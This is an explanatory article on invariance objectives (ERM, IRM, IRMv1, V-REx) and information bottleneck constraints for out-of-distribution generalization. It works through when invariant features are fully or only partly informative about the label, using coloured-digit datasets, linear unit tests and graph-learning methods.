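# Information bottleneck constraints in invariant risk minimization

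## What are invariance objectives, and what is an information bottleneck?

Invariance objectives are training rules for machine-learning models whose data come from several sources. They train the model to reduce its error and also penalise behaviour that differs between sources, on the expectation that whatever holds across the training sources will also hold in new ones. The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background instead of the animal. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach.

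Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tell this story as a thought experiment. Later papers sometimes retell it as a result and credit it to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who report something similar in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial image tagger labels a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but "cow" is missing from its top five labels for cows at the seaside. Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier, trained on 15 animal classes, misclassified 19.06% of new images from the locations it had trained on and 41.04% of images from other locations. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them rose slightly, so removing most of the background did not remove the dependence on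 place. *WildIng* (2026), which concerns wildlife recognition across regions, still uses the dataset, alongside images from the Serengeti.

### Environments, risk and two kinds of feature

An environment is one source or condition of data, such as a camera location, a hospital or a country, with its own joint distribution of inputs Xᵉ and labels Yᵉ. For example, 80% of cow pictures might show grass in one country and 90% in another. That small difference is evidence that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of pooling and shuffling all the data destroys this evidence.

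The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rᵉ(f) = 𝔼[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]

The loss ℓ could be the squared error or, for classification, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means a low worst-case risk over a set ℰ_all that includes environments nobody has seen:

min over f of max over e ∈ ℰ_all of Rᵉ(f)

The goal cannot be achieved unless ℰ_all is restricted so that something stays the same between environments. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that for any binary classifier there is a conceivable environment in which every label is the opposite of the classifier's output, so its error there is 100%.

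The usual assumption is that part of the input has a fixed relation to the label. That part makes up the invariant features (the shape of the animal). The spurious features are the part whose relation to the label changes between environments (the landscape). A structural model, meaning a set of equations for how the data arise, makes this precise. For regression it reads:

Y ← w_inv · Z_inv + ε

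X ← S(Z_inv, Z_spu)

The invariant features Z_inv and the spurious features Z_spu are latent. The learner observes only X, in which the matrix S has mixed the two, much as a photograph mixes an animal and a meadow in one grid of pixels. The weights w_inv are the same in every environment, and the noise ε has mean zero, bounded variance and no dependence on Z_inv. Everything else may vary between environments, including the distribution of Z_inv and whether Z_spu correlates with the label. For classification, a threshold on w_inv · Z_inv replaces the sum, and some labels may be flipped at random.

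### Four objectives and one small problem

Arjovsky and colleagues supply an example small enough to work through by hand. It has no mixing, so X₁ is the invariant feature and X₂ the spurious one:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A test environment may replace the equation for X₂ with anything, such as the constant one million.

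**Empirical risk minimization (ERM)** is ordinary training. With equal amounts of data from each environment in the training set ℰ_tr, it minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ(f)

and rewards low average error, whichever features that error comes from. On the example, the best linear predictor for the pooled data works out as Ŷ = X₁/16 + 15X₂/16. Its squared error is a little under 1 in both environments, whereas the invariant rule Ŷ = X₁ has errors of 10 and 20. By any training metric the spurious rule is far better. Then X₂ becomes one million and the spurious rule misses by more than 900,000. Minimising the worst training risk instead of the average is no way out, since Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the result is a stationary point of some weighted average of the same risks.

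**Invariant risk minimization (IRM)** splits the predictor into a feature extractor Φ, whose output Φ(X) is the representation, and a classifier w that acts on it. ("Classifier" here covers the last layer of a regression model too.) The objective is

min over Φ, w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every e ∈ ℰ_tr

IRM requires a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Without this constraint, it reduces to ERM. For the squared error and the cross-entropy loss, the constraint means that the average label given Φ(X) = h is the same in all training environments, for each value h that occurs in all of them. In the example, the best coefficient on X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. The best coefficient on X₂ alone is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both and IRM rules X₂ out.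 For linear regression under the structural model above, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that an invariance found in training carries over to all environments if the training environments are varied enough and their number grows with the input dimension.

The constraint is awkward to train with, because it holds a separate optimisation problem for each environment. **IRMv1** is the practical approximation. Any rescaling of w can move into Φ, so IRMv1 fixes w at the number 1 and lets Φ be the whole predictor:

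Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

The gradient measures whether scaling all outputs slightly up or down would lower the risk in that environment. IRMv1 therefore penalizes a predictor if rescaling its outputs would lower the risk in any environment. Among linear predictors in the example, only Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = 0 have zero penalty in both environments, and Ŷ = X₁ has the lower risk. But when λ is below about 41, the ERM solution still has a lower total than the invariant rule because it fits the training data much better.

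**V-REx**, from Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, drops the split into w and Φ and penalises the variance of the risks themselves:

β · Varₑ(Rᵉ(f)) + Σₑ Rᵉ(f)

This objective favors equal error across all training environments. At β = 0 it is ERM, and as β grows it is dominated by, and in the limit entirely determined by, how equal the risks are, even if equalizing them means raising the lower ones.

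Equal risk and invariance are different properties, as the small example shows. The invariant rule has risks of 10 and 20, because the label is noisier in the second environment, so V-REx penalises it heavily. The only linear rule with exactly equal risks is Ŷ = X₂, which has risk 1 in both environments. A large β therefore favours the spurious feature. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish a model that fits badly from data that are inherently noisy, and that it performs poorly when label noise differs between environments. It does provide some robustness to covariate shift (a change in how often each input occurs), which the IRM constraint does not address.

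Both penalties can work when the problem suits them. Krueger and colleagues tested them on handwritten digits, coloured so that colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but predicts the wrong label at test time. ERM scored 17.1% on the test environment, IRM 66.9% and V-REx 68.7%, where the best a model can do from shape alone is 75%. They mark some results in that comparison as tuned on the test set. Neither penalty improved much on ERM in their results for PACS, an ordinary image benchmark with the same object classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. ERM scored 85.7%, IRM 84.4% and V-REx 85.8%. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, still treat it as a consistent empirical finding that IRM variants often fail to beat a well-tuned ERM, and they propose another penalty in response.

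### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck

The second idea, the information bottleneck, comes from information theory and concerns how much of the input a representation retains. Its original form does not involve environments.

The Shannon entropy of a discrete variable T is

H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

and measures, in bits, the uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin none. The mutual information between X and T is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once X is known:

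I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

Here H(T|X) is the entropy of T that remains, on average, after one has seen X.

Suppose we toss a fair penny and a fair nickel. The input X records both results, and the label Y is the penny's result. A representation that copies both coins has 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. One that keeps only the penny has 1 bit about each, and one that keeps only the nickel has 1 bit about the input and none about the label. The penny-only representation is preferable because it keeps all the information about the label and nothing else. The information bottleneck is a general way to express this preference.

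Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from lossy compression. A transcript of speech takes up far fewer bits than the sound wave, and for someone who needs only the words it loses nothing. Earlier theory required the engineer to specify in advance which distortions matter. Tishby and colleagues let a second variable, the label, determine that instead. Their method chooses a possibly random mapping from X to T that minimises

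I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term penalizes information the representation keeps about the input, the second rewards information it carries about the label, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. (This β is unrelated to the one in V-REx.) At β = 0, every input maps to the same point, and as β grows without limit, the representation becomes arbitrarily detailed. In the two-coin example with β = 2, keeping only the penny scores −1, keeping both coins scores 0, and keeping only the nickel scores 1. The lowest score is best, so the objective selects the penny alone.

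The trade-off is less smooth than the formula suggests when the input determines the label, as it does in many classification tasks. Suppose that T shows the penny with probability r and is blank otherwise. Then T has r bits about both the input and the label, and the objective equals r(1 − β). This is minimized at r = 0 when β is below 1 and at r = 1 when β is above 1, while at β = 1 every r gives the same value. No β therefore selects an intermediate level of compression. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2018) proves this for any label that is a deterministic function of the input, and shows that the problem remains approximately when the label is nearly deterministic.

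In most neural networks the feature extractor is deterministic as well: the same input always gives the same representation. If its outputs are also discrete, the bottleneck's first term simplifies. Once X is known there is no uncertainty left about Φ(X), so H(Φ(X)|X) = 0 and

I(X;Φ(X)) = H(Φ(X)) − 0 = H(Φ(X))

Limiting how much the representation retains about the input is then the same as limiting the representation's entropy. With a random mapping, the two quantities differ. If T gives the penny's value with a 10% error rate, its entropy is still 1 bit, but its information about the input is only about 0.53 bits.

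Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, minimise H(T) − β · I(T;Y), where H(T) is the entropy of the representation. The original functional is smaller by H(T|X), the noise in the mapping, so unlike theirs it favours noisy representations. Their solution assigns each input deterministically to a single cluster. Tishby and colleagues had remarked that the entropy of the code is normally not the quantity to minimise, because they cared about how many bits it takes to communicate X through T, whereas Strouse and Schwab cared about how many it takes to store T. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) gives the same idea as a hard limit, choosing the map most informative about the label among deterministic maps whose output entropy is at most R. Restricting the number of distinct outputs is one crude way to meet such a limit, since k possible values carry at most log₂ k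 bits.

Real networks output real numbers, and there the neat identity breaks down. The continuous counterpart of entropy is differential entropy,

h(T) = −∫ p(t) log₂ p(t) dt

which depends on the units. Slide a coin along a strip one metre long so that it is equally likely to stop anywhere. The differential entropy of its position is 0 bits in metres and about 10 bits in millimetres. On a half-metre strip, measured in metres, it is −1 bit. A network can therefore lower the differential entropy of its representation just by shrinking all the numbers, without discarding anything. Meanwhile I(X;Φ(X)) is infinite whenever a deterministic Φ(X) has a probability density. Strouse and Schwab exclude continuous T for a related reason: its entropy can fall towards minus infinity, and the best solution sends every input to one value.

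None of these bottleneck formulas refers to environments. Grass and the shape of a cow are both informative about the label in the pooled photographs, so a limit on bits gives no obvious reason to keep the shape. If anything, the colour of the ground seems to take fewer bits to encode. Yet Ahuja and colleagues argue that invariance objectives fail in common classification tasks where the invariant features contain all the information the input has about the label, and that adding an entropy limit to the IRM constraint, a combination they call IB-IRM, fixes this.

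## When do the invariant features tell everything about the label?

Someone who can see the shape of a cow learns nothing more about its species from the meadow. But in the small regression problem above, X₂ copied the label, including its noise, and so removed almost all of the error that X₁ left. Ahuja and colleagues sort problems by whether the other features add information about the label once the invariant features are known, and their argument for an entropy limit depends on this distinction.

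The invariant features are fully informative (FIIF) if, in every environment e,

Yᵉ ⊥ Xᵉ | Z_invᵉ

which reads "the label is independent of the input, given the invariant features". Once Z_inv is known, the rest of the input does not change the probability of any label. The invariant features are partially informative (PIIF) if this fails in at least one environment. In bits, the rest of the input adds

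I(Y;X|Z_inv) = H(Y|Z_inv) − H(Y|X)

and FIIF means that this quantity is zero everywhere.

Z_inv must include all the invariant features here. A map that keeps only whether a handwritten digit is a 7 also has a fixed relation to the label, but it leaves out so much information that using it as Z_inv would make every digit problem count as PIIF.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The two classes look like this:

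FIIF: Z_spu ← Z_inv → Y

PIIF: Z_inv → Y → Z_spu

In both graphs, Z_inv and Z_spu together produce the input X. In the FIIF graph, the background is connected to the label only through the animal, so the two are independent once the animal is fixed. The graph is still FIIF if a common cause, such as a photographer who prefers cows on grass, replaces the arrow between Z_inv and Z_spu. In the PIIF graph, the label causes the spurious feature, which therefore carries some information about whatever influenced the label, including noise. The graph Z_inv ← Y → Z_spu, in which the label causes the invariant features, is also PIIF as long as Z_inv does not fully determine Y.

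### Two sets of coloured digits

Two datasets of coloured digits show the difference in numbers. Both start from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and add colour as the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues built AC-CMNIST ("AC" for anti-causal, because the label causes the colour) as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
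2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label Y.
3. Copy Y into a colour bit, and flip the bit with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0.

In the environment with colour error 0.1, the digit's shape alone predicts the label correctly with probability 0.75, which leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Colour and shape indicate the same label in 70% of images (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). That label is correct with probability 0.675/0.70, or about 0.96, which leaves 0.22 bits of uncertainty. In the other 30% they disagree, and colour is correct with probability 0.225/0.30 = 0.75, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average uncertainty given both features is 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.81, or about 0.40 bits. Colour therefore adds about 0.41 bits of information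 about the label to what shape provides, so the problem is PIIF.

In the environment with colour error 0.2, the same calculation gives about 0.21 bits. In the test environment it gives 0.41 again, because a colour that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. But the relation between colour and label is reversed there, so a model that learned the colour rule in training is usually wrong. Whenever colour and shape disagree in training, colour is the better guess, so the most accurate classifier for the training data ignores shape. It scores 80% and 90% in the training environments and 10% at test.

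CS-CMNIST ("CS" for covariate shift) has a different colour rule. In the version that Ahuja and colleagues use, the label is the digit, so there are ten classes, and each digit has its own colour. In the first training environment, every image has its digit's colour. In the second, 90% of images do and the rest have a random colour. At test time, all colours are random. The shape determines the label, so once the shape is known, colour adds 0 bits of information about the label.

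Colour alone still predicts the label very well in training. It carries all of the roughly 3.3 bits of information about the label in the first environment, and about 2.6 bits in the second if the random colours are evenly spread. The shape also contains all of this information.

### What label noise does and does not change

AC-CMNIST has noisy labels and CS-CMNIST has clean ones, which makes it tempting to equate PIIF with label noise. But a problem can have noisy labels and still be FIIF. The structural model of Ahuja and colleagues for FIIF classification includes noise:

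Y ← 1[w_inv · Z_inv ≥ 0] ⊕ N

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ⊕ N flips the result whenever N = 1, which happens with the same probability q < ½ in every environment. The important assumption is that N is independent of both Z_inv and Z_spu. Given Z_inv, anyone who knows Y knows N and vice versa, so

I(Y;Z_spu|Z_inv) = I(N;Z_spu|Z_inv)

The spurious features add information about the label exactly insofar as they carry information about the noise.

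Changing one step of the AC-CMNIST recipe shows this. Suppose the colour copies the preliminary label instead of the final one, again with error 0.1, and the label noise stays at 25%. The shape still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the final label, and the colour alone still predicts that label correctly 70% of the time. But the colour is now independent of the label flip, so knowing the colour as well as the shape leaves the uncertainty at 0.81 bits. The problem is therefore FIIF with noisy labels.

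PIIF does require label noise, however. If the invariant features determine the label, the rest of the input adds no information about it, whatever the direction of the causal arrows. In the regression example, X₂ − X₁ equals the label noise plus a Gaussian error of variance 1, so it gives a fairly precise estimate of the noise.

### The linear unit tests

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) propose three small problems for checking whether a method finds the invariant features. By default, each problem has five invariant features, five spurious features and three training environments with 10,000 samples each. They shuffle the spurious features across examples in the test data, which breaks the link between those features and the label.

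| Problem | Invariant features | Label | Spurious features | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (regression) | Gaussian, with variance σ² = 0.1, 1.5 or 2 by environment | Average of five noisy linear functions of the invariant features, with noise variance σ² | Noisy linear functions of those five values | PIIF |
| Example 2 (cows and camels) | Near +0.01 for a cow, −0.01 for a camel | 1 if the invariant features sum to more than 0 | Near +1 for grass, −1 for sand; background fits animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases | FIIF |
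| Example 3 (small margin) | Near +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label | A fair coin toss | Near +μ or −μ, depending on the label, with μ drawn anew for each environment | PIIF |

Example 1 is the earlier regression problem in more dimensions. The spurious features are generated from the label's components after noise has been added to them, so they carry information about the noise. Since σ² differs between environments, the average label given the invariant features stays the same, but the spread around that average changes. Some definitions of invariance require the whole distribution to stay fixed, and *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) leaves Example 1 out of its experiments for this reason.

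Example 2 is FIIF by construction, because the label is a function of the invariant features alone. It is difficult because the animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so a linear classifier needs very large weights to use them.

In Example 3 the label produces both the invariant and the spurious features, so, as Aubin and colleagues point out, the best predictor for new environments is not a causal one. Example 3 and AC-CMNIST are both PIIF problems by definition, but in Example 3 the invariant features may determine the label almost completely. Aubin and colleagues' notation gives the noise a variance of 0.1, at which the best rule based on the invariant features would misclassify about 24% of examples. But they report an error of 0.00 for an oracle model trained with shuffled spurious features. That fits a standard deviation of 0.1 much better, since the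 best rule's error would then be about 1%. With that smaller noise, the invariant features leave only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the spurious features can add no more than that, compared with 0.41 bits in AC-CMNIST.

Each problem also has a scrambled version (1S, 2S and 3S), in which a fixed random rotation mixes the ten features. The rotation loses no information, so the class stays the same, but a method can no longer succeed by picking individual input columns.

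### Are human-labelled data fully informative?

Ahuja and colleagues claim that most human-labelled datasets are FIIF. For example, a person labels a 7 as "7" whether it is red or green. Their exception is an image in which the object is blurred, so the annotator has to guess the label from the background.

This is plausible, but they give no evidence for it, and they rely on it when they sort their own photographic datasets. They count Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, as FIIF because they assume that annotators did not need the background. That seems optimistic for photographs from motion-triggered cameras that also work at night. They also count as FIIF a version of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, in which each object class usually has a background of a particular colour. If the colour depends on the recorded label, a mislabelled image tends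 to have the colour of the wrong class, so colour carries a little information about the labelling mistakes.

Labeling mistakes violate FIIF only when they depend on the background, as when an annotator calls every indistinct shape in a desert a coyote. If an annotator instead presses the wrong key at random, the noise is independent of the background and the data remain FIIF.

Even then, the surroundings may add very little information about the label. Suppose there are two classes, 1% of images are too blurred to read, and the object determines the label in all the others. The surroundings can then add at most 0.01 bits on average. So the claim is probably close to right for clear photographs of objects, but probably false under a strict reading of the definition. It doesn't cover labels that come from later events, such as whether a patient recovered, where the input rarely determines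 the label and the outcome may leave traces in the records.

### Why the data do not reveal the class

Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that with real data one does not know which class applies. The definition conditions on Z_inv, which is what the learner is trying to find.

If both training environments of CS-CMNIST gave 90% of digits the colour assigned to their class, the relation between colour and label would be the same in both, and colour would appear to be an invariant feature. A researcher who accepted colour as the only invariant feature would find that shape adds about 0.7 bits of information about the label and conclude that the problem is PIIF. Another who took shape as the invariant feature would find that colour adds none and conclude that it is FIIF. Because both would have the same data, choosing between these conclusions requires knowledge of other environments or of how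 the images were generated.

FIIF can be partly checked without knowing which feature is invariant. Under FIIF, the average label given the whole input equals the average label given Z_inv, so it must be the same in every environment. In AC-CMNIST, a red digit between 5 and 9 has label 1 with probability 0.92 in the first training environment and 0.96 in the second, so accurate measurements of both probabilities would rule out FIIF.

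With photographs, however, hardly any input occurs twice, so the estimates have to come from a trained model, whose errors may well exceed the difference. Finding no difference does not establish FIIF either, because the spurious features may behave alike in the available environments.

### Later uses of the distinction

Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, derive the same two graphs. They assume that the true features are the only direct cause of the label, that the spurious feature does not cause the label even indirectly, and that there are no hidden variables. If the spurious feature and the label are correlated, then either the label causes the spurious feature, which is PIIF, or the two have a common cause. With no hidden variables, that cause can only be the true features, which is FIIF. Their equation for the label is the one above, but it covers both classes because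 it only requires the noise N to be independent of the true features, so N may be related to the spurious one.

Their method needs only one training environment. It trains a first network in the ordinary way and assumes that this network has learned the spurious feature. It then draws a subsample in which, for each prediction of the first network, half the examples have label 0 and half have label 1. Finally, it trains a second network on this subsample, where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

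The assumption that the first network relies on the spurious feature fits PIIF better than FIIF. In AC-CMNIST, colour is the best predictor in training. Under FIIF, no predictor has a lower expected training error than the best one that uses only the invariant features, so the first network must rely on the spurious feature for another reason, perhaps because it is easier to learn. If the network has learned shape instead of colour, the matching step removes the link between shape and label. Li and Xie offer a way to test the assumption, but it requires extra information about the environment.

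Research on graph-structured data has also taken up the distinction. "Graph" here means an input made of nodes and links, such as a molecule, in which a small group of atoms may determine a property while the rest varies with the source of the data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, write C for the invariant part, S for the spurious part and E for the environment:

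FIIF: Y := f_inv(C), S := f_spu(C, E)

PIIF: Y := f_inv(C), S := f_spu(Y, E)

They omit the noise for simplicity. As written, C therefore determines Y in both lines and both are FIIF, so the reader has to put the noise back for the second line to have its intended meaning. They mention in a footnote that real problems can mix the two, but they analyse the pure cases.

In one of Chen and colleagues' test problems, a network must tell whether a graph contains a "house" or a "cycle", and houses mostly occur alongside a hexagon in training. They show that a network that picks out the subgraph with the most information about the label can wrongly include part of the hexagon under both FIIF and PIIF. Under FIIF, it can replace part of the house with an equally informative part of the hexagon without lowering its score. Under PIIF, adding some of the hexagon raises the score.

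Their method, CIGA, therefore also requires that the subgraphs it picks from different graphs with the same label have as much in common as possible. This works if the size of the invariant subgraph is known. If the size is unknown, a second version, CIGAv2, also rewards information about the label in the rest of the graph, provided the rest is no more informative about the label than the chosen subgraph.

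Chen and colleagues also argue that the graph information bottleneck, an earlier method that applies the bottleneck to subgraphs, can work only under FIIF. On a graph version of AC-CMNIST, it scored 15.4%, against 14.0% for ERM and 44.9% for CIGAv2. This result is consistent with their argument but supports it only weakly, because the method did worse than ERM on the other five datasets in the same comparison. IB-IRM reached 39.9% on the coloured digits, even though its environments were drawn at random.

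Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, base their objection to CIGAv2 on splitting the information that C and S together have about the label into four parts: what only C provides, what only S provides, what both provide (redundant information), and what appears only when the two are combined. Under FIIF, all the information S provides about the label is redundant.

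In the 0.1 environment of AC-CMNIST, with equally common labels, the definition they adopt gives about 0.19 bits of redundant information about the label, 0.34 bits from colour alone and 0.07 bits available only from colour and digit together. The digit contributes nothing of its own because it acts like a noisier copy of the colour. In total, colour has 0.53 bits about the label and the digit has 0.19. CIGAv2 requires the leftover part to be no more informative than the chosen one, so it rules out the correct split, in which the digit is chosen and colour is left over, and this is the core of the objection for PIIF.

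Halder and colleagues drop this condition and reward only redundant information. On the coloured-digit graphs, their method scores 69.0%, while CIGAv2 scores 22.6% in their experiments. But GALA, a 2023 successor to CIGA, scores 68.95% without the redundancy term. Both methods compare graphs that an ordinary ERM model classifies correctly with graphs it misclassifies, and this comparison probably accounts for most of the improvement over CIGAv2.

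## Why do penalties on risks alone fail when the invariant features are fully informative?

In an FIIF problem, using the spurious features cannot improve on the best model that ignores them. Ahuja and colleagues show that in classification, ERM can still rely on these features, and a penalty on differences between environments can fail to remove that reliance. A classifier can rely on the spurious features to some extent without making extra mistakes in any training environment, so its training risks are exactly those of a classifier that ignores them.

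### A two-feature example

Ahuja and colleagues adapt their simplest case from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021). It has one invariant bit and one spurious bit:

X_inv ← 0 or 1, with equal probability

Y ← X_inv

X_spu ← X_inv with probability pᵉ, and 1 − X_inv otherwise

We can read X_inv = 1 as a cow's shape and X_spu = 1 as grass. The probability pᵉ is above ½ and differs between environments, for example 0.9 in one and 0.8 in another. The label equals the invariant bit, so the problem is FIIF and has no label noise.

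A linear classifier with its threshold halfway between the classes predicts 1 when the score

w_inv · (X_inv − ½) + w_spu · (X_spu − ½)

is at least 0. Only four inputs are possible. On the two where the bits agree, the score points towards the correct label by ½(w_inv + w_spu). On the two where they disagree, it does so by ½(w_inv − w_spu). Both quantities are positive exactly when

w_inv > |w_spu|

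so every classifier that meets this condition has zero error. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the background, meet it, and so do (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.99). On a plot of w_inv against w_spu, these classifiers fill a right-angled wedge, and only the line down its middle puts no weight on the background.

The condition does not depend on the probability pᵉ, because a classifier in the wedge is right on all four inputs, however often each one occurs. Its error is zero at pᵉ = 0.9 and 0.8, and would still be zero at 0.1, where grass usually goes with camels. The sum of the risks, which ERM minimises, is therefore zero throughout the wedge, as are the worst risk and the variance of the risks, which V-REx penalises.

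The IRM constraint does not help either. It requires only that a classifier reach the lowest possible risk on its representation in every environment, and every classifier in the wedge does so on the representation that keeps both bits. With the 0–1 loss, even the spurious bit alone satisfies the constraint, because "grass means cow" is the best rule for that bit whenever pᵉ is above ½. Its only disadvantage is its error of 10% or 20%. With the cross-entropy loss, the constraint excludes the spurious bit alone, since the probability of a cow given grass is pᵉ, which changes between environments. But it still allows both bits together, since the average label given both is X_inv in every environment. In any FIIF problem, a representation that discards nothing satisfies the constraint for the same reason.

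Ahuja and colleagues point out that even infinitely many training environments would not solve this. In the regression example of Arjovsky and coauthors, a second environment helped because the best coefficient on the spurious feature changed between environments, but no such change occurs here.

The failure is milder than under PIIF. A classifier that uses only the background makes mistakes in training, so ERM rules it out. But ERM and the penalties still allow a classifier that uses the animal and, to a lesser degree, the background.

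### Does the logistic loss help?

In practice, nobody trains a network on the 0–1 loss directly, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual substitute for two classes is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the amount by which the score points towards the correct label. It keeps falling as a correct score grows, so it does distinguish between classifiers in the wedge. The risk in the example becomes

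Rᵉ = pᵉ · ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + (1 − pᵉ) · ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

with a = ½(w_inv + w_spu) for inputs where the bits agree and d = ½(w_inv − w_spu) for inputs where they disagree. For the weights (4, 2), a is 3 and d is 1, and the two losses are 0.049 and 0.313. The table gives the resulting risks and penalties for these weights and three other pairs. The IRMv1 column adds up the squared gradients over both environments.

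| Weights (w_inv, w_spu) | Risk at p = 0.9 | Risk at p = 0.8 | Variance of risks (V-REx) | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.114 |
| (4, 2) | 0.075 | 0.102 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.052 |
| (20, 0) | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| (20, 10) | 0.00067 | 0.00134 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

With this loss, the V-REx penalty does favour the invariant rule. For two environments the variance is

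¼ · (p₁ − p₂)² · [ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) − ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ)]²

which is zero only if a = d, and so only if w_spu = 0.

But the penalty is small, and at moderate weights, some reliance on the background lowers the average risk. With w_inv held at 4, the average risk is lowest at a spurious weight of about 2, because the background adds confidence in the 85% of cases where it is right. (4, 0) has a lower V-REx total than (4, 2) only if β exceeds about 440.

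Scaling up the weights can also reduce the penalty without changing any prediction or the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant one. Multiplying the weights (4, 2) by five, for example, reduces the variance by a factor of about 1,500. The variance shrinks faster than the losses because it is the square of a difference between them. Along every direction in the wedge, both the risks and their variance tend to zero as the weights grow, so the V-REx total has the same lower limit in every direction, whatever β is. Choosing environments that differ more increases the variance only by a fixed factor. With pᵉ at 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 64 times as large for any given weights, and somewhat larger weights cancel that increase.

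IRMv1 does worse here. For a classifier that makes no mistakes, scaling up the outputs always lowers the logistic risk, so the penalty is positive everywhere in the wedge. With w_inv at 4, the penalty is more than twice as large for the invariant rule as for the rule that also uses the background. The worst-case risk is also higher for the invariant rule, at 0.127 against 0.102.

The table partly supports plain ERM. At w_inv = 20, the invariant rule has a lower risk than (20, 10), and gradient descent on this example eventually removes the background's relative weight, though very slowly.

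Ordinary regularisation prevents even that. An ℓ2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the weights, keeps w_inv finite. At any finite w_inv, a small positive w_spu lowers the average logistic risk in proportion to w_spu but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square, so the best solution always has a positive w_spu. An ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the weights' absolute size, tends to set some weights to exactly zero. But Ahuja and colleagues object that the learner receives the features mixed together, so a classifier that uses few latent features may still need many inputs. Suppose the learner observes only the sum X_inv + X_spu and the difference X_inv − X_spu. The absolute weights on these two inputs then add up to the larger of |w_inv| and |w_spu|. In the wedge that is always w_inv, so for a given invariant weight the penalty is the same however much the classifier uses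 the background.

Label noise helps in this example. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, the correct probability for a cow-shaped animal is 0.75 on either background. A logistic model can only output the same probability on both if w_spu = 0, so its unique best weights are about (2.2, 0). This depends on the model being simple. For a related example in their appendix, Ahuja and colleagues use a predictor that thresholds the score and then outputs 1 − q or q, where q is the noise rate. In our example, this predictor outputs 0.75 or 0.25, and every classifier in the wedge again has the same cross-entropy. A neural network can approximate such a step.

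### When is reliance on the background harmful?

As long as the spurious bit is 0 or 1 at test time, none of this matters, because every classifier in the wedge is right on all four inputs. Now suppose that X_spu measures how green the background is and that a new location has the value −3. With weights (1, 0.5), the score of a cow there is

1 · (1 − ½) + 0.5 · (−3 − ½) = −1.25

and the classifier calls it a camel. With weights (1, 0), the score is +0.5 and the answer is right.

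For positive w_spu, a classifier misclassifies cows when X_spu is below ½ − w_inv/(2w_spu), and camels when it is at or above ½ + w_inv/(2w_spu). For weights (1, 0.5), these limits are −0.5 and 1.5. The limits depend only on the ratio of the weights, so (4, 2) and (20, 10) have the same limits, and the large drop in V-REx variance from the first to the second adds no robustness. Weights of (100, 1) would move the limits to −49.5 and 50.5. Relying less on the background lets the classifier stay correct under larger changes in X_spu, but it stays correct under every change only if w_spu = 0.

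The support of a feature is the set of values with positive probability or density. Support overlap means that every value in the support of the test environments is also in the support of some training environment. This condition does not limit how often a value occurs, so an environment where cows almost never stand on grass still satisfies it. Ahuja and colleagues define the condition for the invariant features, the spurious features and the two jointly. The joint version is stricter because every combination of values possible at test time must also be possible in training.

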